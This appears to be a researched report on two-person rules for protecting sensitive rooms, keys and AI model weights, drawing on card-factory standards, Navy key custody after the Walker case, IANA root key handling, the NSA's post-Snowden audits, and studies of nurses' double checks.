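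The specification also includes a delayed exit, typically 15 seconds, with a warning sign on the door. The delay gives guards time to look at a camera, but it also keeps a frightened person from getting out. The designer has to follow the fire code on where such a delay is acceptable.

Emergency exits in a card factory were not allowed to open from the outside or lead into a more secure area. Fire doors inside the building needed the usual access controls if people could close them by hand. Doors that stayed locked open until the fire alarm closed them were exempt, but when they close, they can split one large room into two and leave a person alone on each side.

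A dishonest employee could set off the fire alarm and stay behind while the partner evacuates. If the partner leaves through the emergency exit, the badge count will still be two. After an evacuation, someone should check who reached the assembly point, and guards should review the video. A team of two or more can then search the room and reset the count before normal work resumes.

The locks, readers, sensors and the computer that holds the count all need backup power during a power failure. The PCI Security Standards Council required 48 hours of backup power, immediate notice when the backup took over, and a plan for longer outages. WBDG's specification lets designers choose locks that keep people out during a power failure but let those inside leave.

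If the computer restarts with a count of zero while two people are inside, their movements will set off an alarm. If it restores an old count of two after one person has left, it may not detect that the other is alone. Recounting the people after any restart is safer than relying on the saved count.

If a technician collapses beside a rack, the count stays at two even though only one person can act. The colleague should call for help and start first aid without worrying about the rule. If the colleague has to run out for help, the alarm will at least bring the guards. Card factories also needed emergency buttons in places such as the vault, and the target was for someone to start checking what had happened within two minutes.

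Paramedics won't have badges, so guards have to let them in and, if possible, send an authorized pair with them. A thief might fake a collapse to get an accomplice inside, but delaying every ambulance crew to prevent this would do more harm than good. It is better to watch the crew, record what they carry out, and inspect the equipment afterward.

### Changing shifts

Shift changes are easier, as long as the new team enters before the old one leaves. If Chris and Dana relieve Ana and Ben, the count goes from two to four as Chris and Dana enter, and back to two as Ana and Ben leave.

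They could also change one at a time. Chris enters, Ana leaves, Dana enters and Ben leaves, so the count goes 3, 2, 3, 2. Ben and Chris are the only people inside until Dana enters, so the system must accept them as a pair. If Chris is late, Ana must either wait or leave with Ben and lock the room.

The card rules allowed employees in only during their authorized working hours. If Ana and Ben's access ends at 4:00, when Chris and Dana's begins, a small delay could prevent a proper handover. A 15-minute overlap between shifts would avoid this. After someone's access expires, the door should block them from entering but always let them leave.

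### The administrator who invents a colleague

Whoever controls the access software may be able to defeat all these rules. A dishonest administrator could create a record for a fake employee and give the badge to an outside accomplice. Two people would then walk through the vestibule, and every sensor would count two occupants. The administrator could also switch off the two-person rule for an hour or change the count directly.

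The PCI Security Standards Council required two people to control the stock of unassigned badges. Each administrator had a separate login and could make changes only on site. The system had to log every change. The security manager reviewed the access reports weekly, and a senior manager who hadn't made the changes reviewed them monthly.

Such reviews might expose J. Smith only after the theft. To prevent it, the system could keep a new badge inactive until another person has checked the employee's identity and approved the badge. A one-day delay before activation would give the security manager time to notice an unexpected name. Changes in role should require the same approval, since an administrator could also give a real employee a role that grants access they shouldn't have.

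At the root key facility, the System Administrator programs the doors under escort. IANA also requires a manager to approve each new user first, and has security staff check the user's background report and photo ID and keep the blank cards. The weak point is the list of users that the manager later reviews, because the System Administrator produces it. An administrator who could falsify the list might hide an extra name, so it would be safer for the manager to receive it directly from the system.

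### What a badge count does not prove

Someone who presents a valid badge may have borrowed, found or copied it. New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), warns that attackers can capture the data needed to clone an access card without its holder knowing. Anti-passback will reject the copy if the real badge is already inside, but not if the real badge is still outside.

A PIN helps against a stolen or cloned card, but the owner can share it along with the card. A fingerprint or hand scan ties entry more closely to a particular person, though an accomplice who enrolled under a false name would still pass. WBDG's specification requires these readers to check that the finger or hand belongs to a living person. It also requires hand readers to raise an alarm after three failed attempts.

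Even if a door counts people perfectly, the two people inside may not be able to see each other, especially in a large data hall with dozens of rows of tall racks. The council's definition of a room might not help, because an open aisle between racks has no door or curtain.

An operator could divide the hall into small cages and count the people in each. This would bring the pair closer together, but it would add doors, readers and possible fire hazards. Wearable radio tags could measure the distance between the two people, but Thiergart and colleagues forbid wireless devices in Red Zones.

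Cameras can fill some of the gap. The council wanted them to cover the high security area without blind spots, so guards could notice if one person disappeared behind a machine. But cameras in server rooms couldn't zoom, and the factory had to position them so they didn't show keystrokes or screens. This kept guards from learning passwords, but also meant only a colleague standing nearby could see what someone was typing.

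## How are storage media and hardware moved without leaving one person alone with them?

Counting people at a door protects a drive only while it stays in the room. Once someone carries it out, the organization has to rely on locked containers, seals, couriers and signed records. These maintain a chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held an object, when, and in what condition they handed it over. Armed forces move secret codes this way, and Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to move some copies of model weights by hand too.

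### Two combinations and two couriers

Military encryption machines need secret settings, called keying material, which may be a printed list or a file in a portable loading device. Anyone who copies the settings may be able to read the messages they protect. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) requires two-person integrity for top-secret keying material from when a unit receives it until the unit destroys it or passes it on. Whenever the material is out of its container, the two people must constantly watch it and each other. The U.S. Air Force also applies two-person integrity to all its top-secret keys.

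The container's lock needs two combinations, A and B, and nobody may know both, change both, or test both after a change. A locksmith can prepare the lock, but only someone authorized to know a combination may choose and enter it. If one person learns both, the unit must change them, take an inventory and report the incident.

The written copies of the combinations kept for emergencies are a weak point. The Navy wants each combination wrapped in foil and sealed in its own envelope, but both envelopes may be kept in the same safe, with a single lock. The seals need to be inspected only once a month, so someone who can open that safe could read both combinations and have weeks to use them before anyone noticed a torn envelope.

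When a unit uses its own couriers to move top-secret keying material, it must send two people. They carry written authorization, and the recipient knows when to expect them and can act if they are late. The material travels in two opaque wrappers. The inner one shows the classification and who may open it, while the outer one shows little more than the addresses, so a thief can't pick out the valuable package. The Navy also limits how many future editions of a key can go in one package, to reduce the damage if a package is lost.

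Locks can sometimes replace the second courier. One member of an aircrew may carry a loaded device to the flight line alone if it is in a box with approved combination locks. That person could still steal the box, but would have trouble opening and returning it without leaving traces.

At a handover, the people involved check the items against a list. For printed codes, they may also do a page check, confirming that every page is there and signing a record. A page check reveals whether a page is missing, but not whether someone has photographed the pages.

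### What changed after the Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, photographed keying material and sold it to the Soviet Union. He later said that K Mart protected its toothpaste better than the Navy protected its top secrets, the U.S. Naval Institute reported in 1989. From at least 1967 until he retired from the Navy in 1976, he sold material that he handled himself, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. The other key member of the ring was his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a Navy communications specialist. The FBI arrested both men in 1985, along with Walker's son and brother. *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached* (Wilson and Marcus, 1985) reports that Navy officials believed the ring had enabled the Soviets to read some of the most secret messages to the fleet in the 1960s.

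The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reports that the Navy's first response included ordering strict enforcement of an existing rule that two people be present when staff destroyed secret documents. The Navy also began random inspections and planned eventually to halve the number of security clearances, which nearly 900,000 of its one million people held. Two witnesses can confirm that a code list was destroyed, but they can't tell whether someone photographed it earlier.

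In November 1985, the Pentagon's Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices went further. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets*, recommended that employees generally not work alone where top-secret material was used or stored. The commission also found that the department had no special eligibility criteria for people who handled codes, and that it formally monitored stability only in people with access to nuclear weapons. One of the commissioners was Fred Iklé, who had proposed locks for nuclear weapons in 1958.

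The military adopted a mild version of the rule against working alone. According to *Security Checks*, a Navy training text, one person could stay in a top-secret area alone briefly during normal working hours, and the area didn't have to be a no-lone zone. The rule for cryptographic material was stricter, but its start is harder to date. In a 2005 comment on Schneier on Security, a veteran signing as Boyd recalled that two-person control of this material came in after Walker's arrest. Everyone had to belong to one of two groups, presumably one for each combination, which he called a scheduling nightmare. This is one man's memory after twenty years, but it fits the Navy's later manual.

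A second person watching Walker constantly would have been a much greater obstacle than a witness at the shredder, because he would have needed an inattentive or dishonest partner each time he took out his camera.

### How the root key travels

The operator of the internet's root key relies less on guarding its couriers because it moves a new key before the key is worth stealing. Staff generate the key and put encrypted copies on two smartcards or backup devices for each site. IANA requires staff to seal the cards or devices in signed, labeled, tamper-evident bags before taking them out of the building, and only staff in a trusted role may carry them. Any temporary shares of the key that decrypts the copies are divided among several couriers.

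The new key can't go into use until every copy is safely stored at its destination. If the chain of custody for any copy breaks, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. If a courier left a bag unattended at an airport, ICANN would therefore have to hold another ceremony to create a new key, but the lapse would not endanger the naming system. Once a key is in use, no device that contains it may leave the facilities.

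A thief who opens a tamper-evident bag might replace it with an identical one. Serial numbers and signatures make this harder, as long as the recipient compares them with a record that traveled separately. A dishonest courier who carries both the bag and the record can replace both.

An AI company can't follow IANA's rule exactly, because model weights are valuable as soon as training ends, whereas a root key is useless until resolvers trust it. But the company can encrypt the drive and hold back the encryption key until the drive arrives with its seal intact. If the seal is broken, the company destroys the key and starts again.

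### Moving a model between two sites

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues places systems with direct access to the weights in isolated Weight Enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an intruder who controlled the systems inside would take too long to send the weights out. Each enclave must be in a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Transfers above the limit must therefore go on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft does not define those safeguards or set a figure for the limit.

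The size of a copy of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters occupies 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 2 terabytes at 16 bits. A 2-terabyte drive can fit in a shirt pocket.

A training checkpoint, which lets the company resume training where it stopped, is much larger than the weights alone. For each weight, one common method stores a 16-bit copy, a 32-bit copy, and two 32-bit running averages that guide the next adjustment, for a total of 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter. The last column below shows how long each copy would take to leave an enclave if outbound transfers were limited to one megabyte per second, an illustrative figure.

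| What the company moves | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 terabyte | 12 days |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| Training checkpoint | 14 | 14 terabytes | 162 days |

Suppose the company wants to send the 16-bit version from Site A to Site B. The procedure below is one way to supply the missing safeguards. It combines the rules for military codes and root keys with a routine from *SneakerNet Transfers*, the instructions for Librarian, a program that manages large data sets. In that routine, the sender lists the files in a manifest, and the recipient loads the files, checking them against the manifest, and confirms that they arrived.

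| Step | Who takes part | Signatures and seals | Where the encryption key is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the transfer | Two people at Site A, at least one of them a custodian of the weights | Both sign an order that names the files, the drive, the couriers and the arrival time. | Nowhere yet |
| 2. Encrypt and copy | Two custodians at Site A | Both sign a manifest with the drive's serial number and the hashes of the files, before and after encryption. | Site A |
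| 3. Pack | The same two | Both sign a numbered bag, lock it in a case with two combinations and put a numbered seal on the case. | Site A |
| 4. Hand over to the couriers | The same two and two couriers | All four sign for the case and its seal number. | Site A |
| 5. Deliver | The couriers and two custodians at Site B | All four sign after comparing the seal with the number that Site A sent separately. | Site A |
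| 6. Open | The custodians at Site B, who know one combination each | Both sign that the bag, the serial number and the hashes of the encrypted files match. | Site A |
| 7. Release the key | Two custodians at Site A | Both approve the release. | Both sites |
| 8. Load | The custodians at Site B | Both confirm to Site A that the decrypted files match the manifest. | Both sites |
| 9. Clear up | The custodians at Site B, with Site A deleting its copy of the key | Both sign a record that they destroyed the drive. | Nowhere |

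The encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so it can cross a slow connection almost instantly. Site A's hardware security module can encrypt it so that only the module at Site B can decrypt it. If the company doesn't trust any connection between the sites, other couriers can take the key later by a different route.

The U.S. Navy likewise requires encrypted media and the key that decrypts them to go in separate shipments. But a courier who hand-carries a loaded encryption device may also carry the small key that activates it, as long as the two are in different packages. Separate packages protect against a lost bag, but not against a dishonest courier or a robber who takes both. For model weights, the drive and its key should never be with the same person.

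#### What the second person adds

A second courier adds little protection against theft of the weights, because the encryption key is still at Site A and a stolen drive holds two terabytes of unreadable data. The second courier is more useful for preventing loss or substitution. A drive contains its own small computer, and a tampered one might attack the machine at Site B before any software could check the files. The seal and the second courier make it harder to swap the drive on the way.

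A second person matters much more at either end of the trip than during it. The weights are readable while the custodians at Site A copy them, and someone working alone could write a second, unencrypted drive or keep a copy of the key. Someone working alone at Site B could do the same while loading the files. The second custodian also has to understand the commands, because an extra copy to another drive may look much like the authorized one. A company short of trained staff would do better to send one courier than to leave one custodian alone with the weights.

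A thief could also copy the encrypted drive in transit, return it, and hope to get the key years later. Deleting the key at both sites protects against this, provided nobody kept a copy of the key.

The procedure takes 22 signatures per delivery, which is manageable when deliveries are occasional. But Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company might train one model at several sites and exchange updates on physical media every day. One delivery in each direction would take 44 signatures a day, or about 16,000 a year, and people who sign that often may stop reading the seal numbers.

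### Getting rid of old drives

Drives also leave the server room when they fail or wear out. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction of retired hardware, because someone might recover model weights from it. A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, yet a specialist may still be able to read its chips.

NIST's guidance on erasing media distinguishes three levels. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands, which protects against simple recovery tools. Purging should protect against laboratory recovery methods too, and destroying also makes the drive unusable. The second revision of the guidance was published in September 2025, according to SNIA, a data-storage industry association.

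If a drive has only ever held encrypted data, deleting every copy of the key can be enough to purge it. This works even on a dead drive, as long as the key was stored elsewhere. A company that isn't sure about either condition should shred the drive finely enough to break every memory chip.

Two people should check the drive's serial number when it leaves the rack and again at the shredder. Otherwise a technician could shred an old drive and keep the real one. The Navy requires two cleared people to destroy physical keying material, normally within 12 hours after it expires. It lets a single manager delete electronic keys from its central management system because the software records who did it. Neither witnesses at the shredder nor a deletion record can show whether somebody copied the data first.

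Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to retire thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold many of them to a third party, and some ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. The firm recovered only a small share. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a $35 million penalty against the business for failing to protect the data of about 15 million customers.

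To prevent this, the firm needed someone to check the serial numbers of the drives that left against proof that the contractor had destroyed them, not a second person in the server room. The Commission also found that 42 servers from a separate program were missing, and that the firm had for years failed to turn on encryption software it already had. IANA requires the root key operator to verify how contractors destroy equipment that holds sensitive data, and to keep an inventory that records what happened to each retired device.

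### Inspecting new hardware

An attacker who can reach a server before delivery may be able to add a component that leaks data later. Two technicians who install the server together will probably not notice the component unless they can compare the server with a trusted record of what should be inside.

Apple described such a process in 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives a certificate only after these checks, and customers' devices won't send data to a server without one. A single dishonest installer therefore can't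 put a server into service just by plugging it in.

The outside observer has much the same role as the volunteers at a root key ceremony. But neither the observer nor the images can reveal a flaw that was already in a chip's design when Apple recorded it.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that the security features work. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects a whole batch, but it can easily miss a single sabotaged chip. If an attacker has altered one chip in a delivery of 1,000, a random sample of 50 has only a 5 percent chance of including it.

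## What happened when the NSA put its administrators under a two-person rule?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, adopted a two-person rule in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents from its systems. Three years later, Department of Defense auditors found that the agency followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to its server rooms, but that some racks inside were unlocked.

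### Which steps could a second person have interrupted?

The main public source on the NSA's measures is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). It dates Snowden's theft to between August 2012 and May 2013, when he worked in Hawaii, and describes his method only as "various techniques". He took 1.5 million documents in ten months, or about 5,000 a day, so he must have used software to gather most of them.

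Snowden spent most of that time as a system administrator. Administrators have broad access so they can keep systems running, and he could open many files without help. For others, he may have used a colleague's credentials. According to a memo the NSA sent to Congress in February 2014, a civilian employee typed his password at Snowden's computer, unaware that Snowden could capture it. A month earlier, Snowden had denied stealing passwords. If the memo is right, a second person was beside him and unintentionally helped him.

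A locked server room does not stop an administrator from collecting files over the network from a desk. A second administrator who had to approve large copying jobs might have asked Snowden why he needed so many files, although Snowden could have said he was making a backup.

The best opportunity to stop Snowden was probably when he copied the files to something he could carry. He wrote in his memoir that he used memory cards small enough to hide in a Rubik's Cube. A colleague watching the computer could have seen him insert a card, whereas a guard at the exit would have had to find it.

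### Two measures under one name

In June 2013 General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. At a conference in Aspen the next month, he said it would also lock its server rooms and admit people only in pairs. Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, compared the approach to the handling of nuclear weapons. In December Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's response to the leaks, told Reuters that the agency's measures included two-person control wherever someone could get at its data.

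These announcements combined two measures. One requires a second administrator for sensitive operations on data, such as copying files to a portable drive. This is a form of dual authorization, or of two-person integrity if the second administrator watches the work. The other requires two people for access to data centers and machine rooms, which guards against someone pulling out a drive or plugging in a device. The public accounts don't suggest that Snowden needed to do either.

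The auditors examined only the second measure, which the NSA calls two-person access. The public version of their report blacks out most of the agency's list of initiatives, so it isn't clear whether the list included a second administrator for data operations. One visible item, two-stage authentication, sounds similar but involves one person proving their identity in two ways.

Even the definition of two-person access is partly blacked out. The visible part requires two authorized people, but the public can't tell whether they had to stay together and watch each other or only had to open the door together.

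### What did the auditors find in the machine rooms?

The NSA's response to the leaks, called Secure the Net, grew to 40 initiatives. Some tightened controls on computer systems or data, and the rest increased oversight of staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress required the Defense Department's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses the theft exposed. Between January and July 2016, the auditors examined seven initiatives they considered higher risk. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They didn't choose the sites at random, so their results don't show how common the problems were across the agency.

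| Initiative | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| New model for system administration | Effective | The NSA had defined tiers of access and a policy for each. |
| Count of system administrators | Effective | The NSA had sorted administrators into tiers and removed access from users who didn't need it. |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly implemented | Racks were unlocked at three sites, and guidance on managing keys was missing. |
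| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly implemented | It didn't cover all high-risk users. |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | It didn't cover everyone with privileged access. |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose after the NSA made people reapply. |
| Fewer people authorized to move data on removable media | Not effective | The number rose after the first count. |

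The auditors tested two-person access by reading the procedures, interviewing the managers of the rooms, reviewing logs and trying to get into server racks. They found unlocked racks and other unsecured sensitive equipment in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the NSA also didn't oversee people and equipment inside the rooms closely enough.

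Unlocked racks weaken a two-person rule at the door, because two technicians who enter together can each reach a server out of the other's sight.

The missing guidance on keys matters as much as the unlocked racks. If one technician can sign out every rack key, locking the racks will keep out strangers but still let that technician work alone. The agency had to decide who could hold each key, who could issue it, and what to do if someone lost one.

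The NSA was only a tenant at the North Carolina laboratory, which might have made it harder to change the locks there. But it controlled the sites in Texas and Utah, so tenancy can't explain the unlocked racks at those sites.

### More people could move data

Data transfer agents are the people authorized to move data on or off the NSA's systems with removable media. Reducing their number would have left fewer people able to copy files onto a drive as part of their normal work. The agency was keeping its list of agents by hand when the file became corrupted in the months before the leaks, so nobody knew how many there were.

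In January 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted this authority apply for it. It reported a reduction after comparing the number of applications received by March with an earlier estimate, which it admitted was unsubstantiated. The number of approved agents rose steadily over the next 12 months. The figures are blacked out in the public report, so the size of the increase is unknown.

The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had been to overhaul the process and vet all the agents, not to reduce their number. Some of the new agents may have needed the authority for their jobs. But the agency had told its overseers that it was reducing the number of people who could move data this way, and the number rose after the first count.

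Something similar happened with privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires. Alexander said in August 2013 that the NSA would cut its system administrators by 90 percent. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from some users and made them justify getting it back. According to its records, it finished reducing the number of privileged users in July, while people were still reapplying. The number then rose continuously through May 2016, the end of the period the auditors examined.

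The NSA revoked some people's access, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the audit, describes as a cull of its administrators. The agency couldn't document how many privileged users it had before or after the cuts. It had kept the original count in a spreadsheet that it no longer had.

### Complete on paper

The auditors concluded that the NSA had acted without a strategy, a detailed plan, or criteria for when a measure was complete. Working groups discussed what would be sufficient but didn't document those discussions. In some cases, staff declared an initiative complete before writing the internal report on it. The agency did not assess the risks to its operations until April 2016, almost three years after the leaks.

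An organization can report success while racks are open, depending on how it defines the measure. If the measure is "introduce two-person access", a manager could reasonably mark it complete once the site installs a second badge reader at the door. If the measure is "nobody can be alone at an open rack", the same site would have to check its racks, its keys and what people do inside. The second definition takes longer to meet but is closer to the rule's purpose.

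The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to some of the criticism. The auditors had written that officials were more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency asked them to describe its approach as tactical and reactionary instead, because it had acted urgently to limit the danger from insiders. It also argued that finishing the remaining initiatives by June 2015 had not been feasible, and that no organization can eliminate insider risk.

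In a formal response, the agency called its progress "a good news story". It said it had kept its intelligence work going while changing a vast network, and that it relied on many layers of defense rather than any one measure. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some risks and had been under pressure, but they didn't change the report. They wrote that the NSA should have had a strategy anyway, and they asked for more detail on several promised improvements.

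The NSA's defense has some merit. Waiting for a complete plan in the summer of 2013 would have left known weaknesses open, and a quick change to a lock can be worth making before there is a written policy. But urgency doesn't explain why the agency still had no guidance on keys three years later.

The audit was secret until June 2017, when the inspector general released a redacted version in response to a Freedom of Information Act request (Government Executive, 2017). The redactions cover most of the findings on two-person access, including much of what the auditors saw in the rooms, so the racks may have been left unlocked through a few oversights or as a common practice.

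### The finding persists

In 2018 the NSA's inspector general began publishing unclassified versions of its twice-yearly reports to Congress. The first listed two-person access among the significant problems that inspections had found and the agency had not yet fixed. The office again reported that the two-person controls were "not properly implemented for data centers and equipment rooms" (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019), and it repeated the finding the following spring (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2020).

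It still appeared in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) and in both editions of the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which covered the periods ending that March and September. By September 2022, more than nine years had passed since Alexander announced the rule.

Because their wording is nearly identical, these reports are less informative than six separate findings would be. The office may have repeated the sentence while the same recommendations stayed open. But only 11 of the 351 inspection recommendations outstanding in September 2022 were more than five years old. The rest came after the 2016 audit, so inspectors were probably still finding new cases. The reports don't include the number of sites or specify whether the problem was a broken reader, an unlocked rack or a technician working alone.

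The inspector general's office also reviewed 57 inspections of NSA field sites between August 2014 and December 2020. It found many of the same problems at several sites, if not all of them. The public summary doesn't include a figure for two-person access.

Removable media remained a problem too. The office had audited how the NSA managed and monitored them, and the agency said it had put controls in place. The office scheduled a review of the controls for December 2021, then for September 2022, and was still testing them at the end of that month. A separate 2021 audit of the agency's security and counterintelligence staff found increased risks in several areas, including the removal of classified material. It also found that the staff couldn't account for 46 percent of their confiscation forms, which were on paper and passed through several offices.

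### Why the rule is hard to apply everywhere

A two-person rule has to work in every room that holds the same data, because a thief can choose the weakest one. Suppose an agency has 50 server rooms, each of which follows the rule on 95 percent of days, and lapses in one room don't affect the others. All 50 rooms will follow it on only 8 percent of days (0.95⁵⁰). If each room follows it on 99 percent of days, that figure rises to 61 percent. An insider can't enter all 50 rooms, but may know which nearby room has a door that doesn't latch.

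The rule also needs enough people. In 2021 the NSA Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had too few staff to consistently perform the two-person checks it required in part of its targeting system. Those checks didn't involve server rooms, but a site with only one technician on duty at night has the same problem.

These problems arose at an agency with cleared staff, guarded buildings, a large budget and a recent disaster to motivate it. A private company with only a few rooms to protect might find the rule easier to enforce, but buying the equipment and announcing the rule may not be enough.

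### Did it prevent any thefts?

The audits compared the NSA's controls with its policies. They didn't count attempted thefts or examine whether a second person's presence had deterred anyone, so they can't show how well two-person access works when people follow it.

Later thefts don't show whether the rule worked either. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, pleaded guilty to taking classified material home from 2010 to March 2015, continuing well after the agency announced its new measures. His case shows that material could still leave the agency, but not that the two-person rule failed, because a rule for server rooms doesn't cover a developer who takes home material from his own work.

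Even a clear fall in thefts after 2013 would be hard to attribute to the two-person rule, because the NSA introduced dozens of measures at about the same time and the publicity around Snowden probably made colleagues more suspicious of one another.

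## Does the second person notice what the first one does?

The NSA's auditors checked whether racks were locked, but not whether a technician's partner would notice a theft. No public study seems to have tested that. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often check a medicine before giving it, and from laboratory experiments on shared inspection tasks. In these studies, adding a second person sometimes catches many more errors and sometimes no more. The result depends a lot on whether the second person repeats the check or just agrees with the first.

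### Nurses checking medicines

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes how her team watched 298 nurses give about 5,100 doses of medicine at a children's hospital in Sydney. For most medicines, hospital policy required an independent double check, in which two nurses each verify the drug and dose without telling the other what to expect.

The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked about 94 percent of these in some way, but only 36 checks, or 1 percent, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse shared information with the other, such as the drug's name, which makes it easy for the second nurse to see what they expect.

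These double checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Nurses may do better when doubt prompts them to ask for a second opinion, though those who ask may also be more careful in general.

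Because independent checks were so rare, the study couldn't show whether they work. Westbrook's team therefore ran a randomized trial with 82 nurses, who prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent second check. The last column below shows the share of errors two people would catch if each did as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were unrelated. For all nurses, that is 1 − 0.337², or 89 percent.

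| Nurses | Errors caught alone | Errors caught with a second check | Expected from two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Experienced nurses got most of the benefit expected from two independent checks. Less experienced nurses got none, and their small decline could be due to chance. Some errors may have been hard for anyone to spot, which would limit the gain even if both nurses tried their best.

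Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs caught more errors overall. For a two-person rule, this means that having a partner made the nurses in this trial less careful, at least on average, but did not make the pair worse than one nurse alone.

Other research doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. In a simulation that the review covered, pairs did better than the single-check group, but most pairs still missed the planted errors. Seven of 21 pairs caught them, compared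 with 2 of 22 in the single-check group.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, objected to the review's conclusion and defended using the checks selectively in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. Westbrook would go further and end mandatory checks, and she cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped them for high-risk medicines. Errors and deaths there did not increase over 40 months, though a comparison at one unit can't rule out other causes.

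Even a check of the right thing can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that a double check could have caught before the drug reached the patient, but it caught none of them. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the error.

Hospitals also use a second nurse to prevent staff from stealing opioids, but these studies didn't measure whether that works. Having a second nurse might discourage theft even if it does nothing to prevent dosing errors.

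### Why people relax when someone else is checking

People tend to put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people pulled a rope less hard and clapped more quietly when they were in a group. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner seems very good at the task, and when both people are doing the same thing. All three conditions can apply to two people watching a server rack.

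Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether two people catch more of an automated system's mistakes than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment on this question, with 48 pairs and 48 individuals in a simple flight simulator. A computer announced events that needed a response. It failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong instructions, which participants could have detected from gauges and a map that were always right.

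On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. Telling people they must verify the computer's instructions made no clear difference, nor did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the kinds of mistakes people make with automation reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59.

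The participants were students, and the co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve while they watched. But a technician's escort may have email to answer.

In another experiment, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people had to catch an automated system's failures while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, this shortfall disappeared and pairs outperformed individuals.

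But loafing isn't inevitable. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search blurred images for the letter E. In the first experiment, some participants worked alone, and others believed they were one of two inspectors who couldn't see each other's results. Individuals found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two people working independently.

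In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. After the marks stopped, they found about a third of the targets, much like people working alone. Pairs still did considerably better than individuals.

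In the two experiments where pairs had no advantage, people had other work to do at the same time. In Cymek's experiments, people had only one task, and each made a complete search. An escort who only watches should therefore notice more than one who is also making repairs, though neither set of experiments directly compared the two.

#### Signatures, seniority and rare events

People can also sign for a check they didn't do, so a record of two signatures doesn't show that either person looked. In a simulation called the *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons nurses skip or weaken checks, including interruptions, high workload, having no second nurse nearby, and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

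Rank can keep a person silent even after they notice something. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. In a server room, a junior escort who thinks an engineer has opened the wrong rack may assume that the engineer knows better. That assumption may usually be correct, which makes it harder for the escort to speak up when the engineer is wrong.

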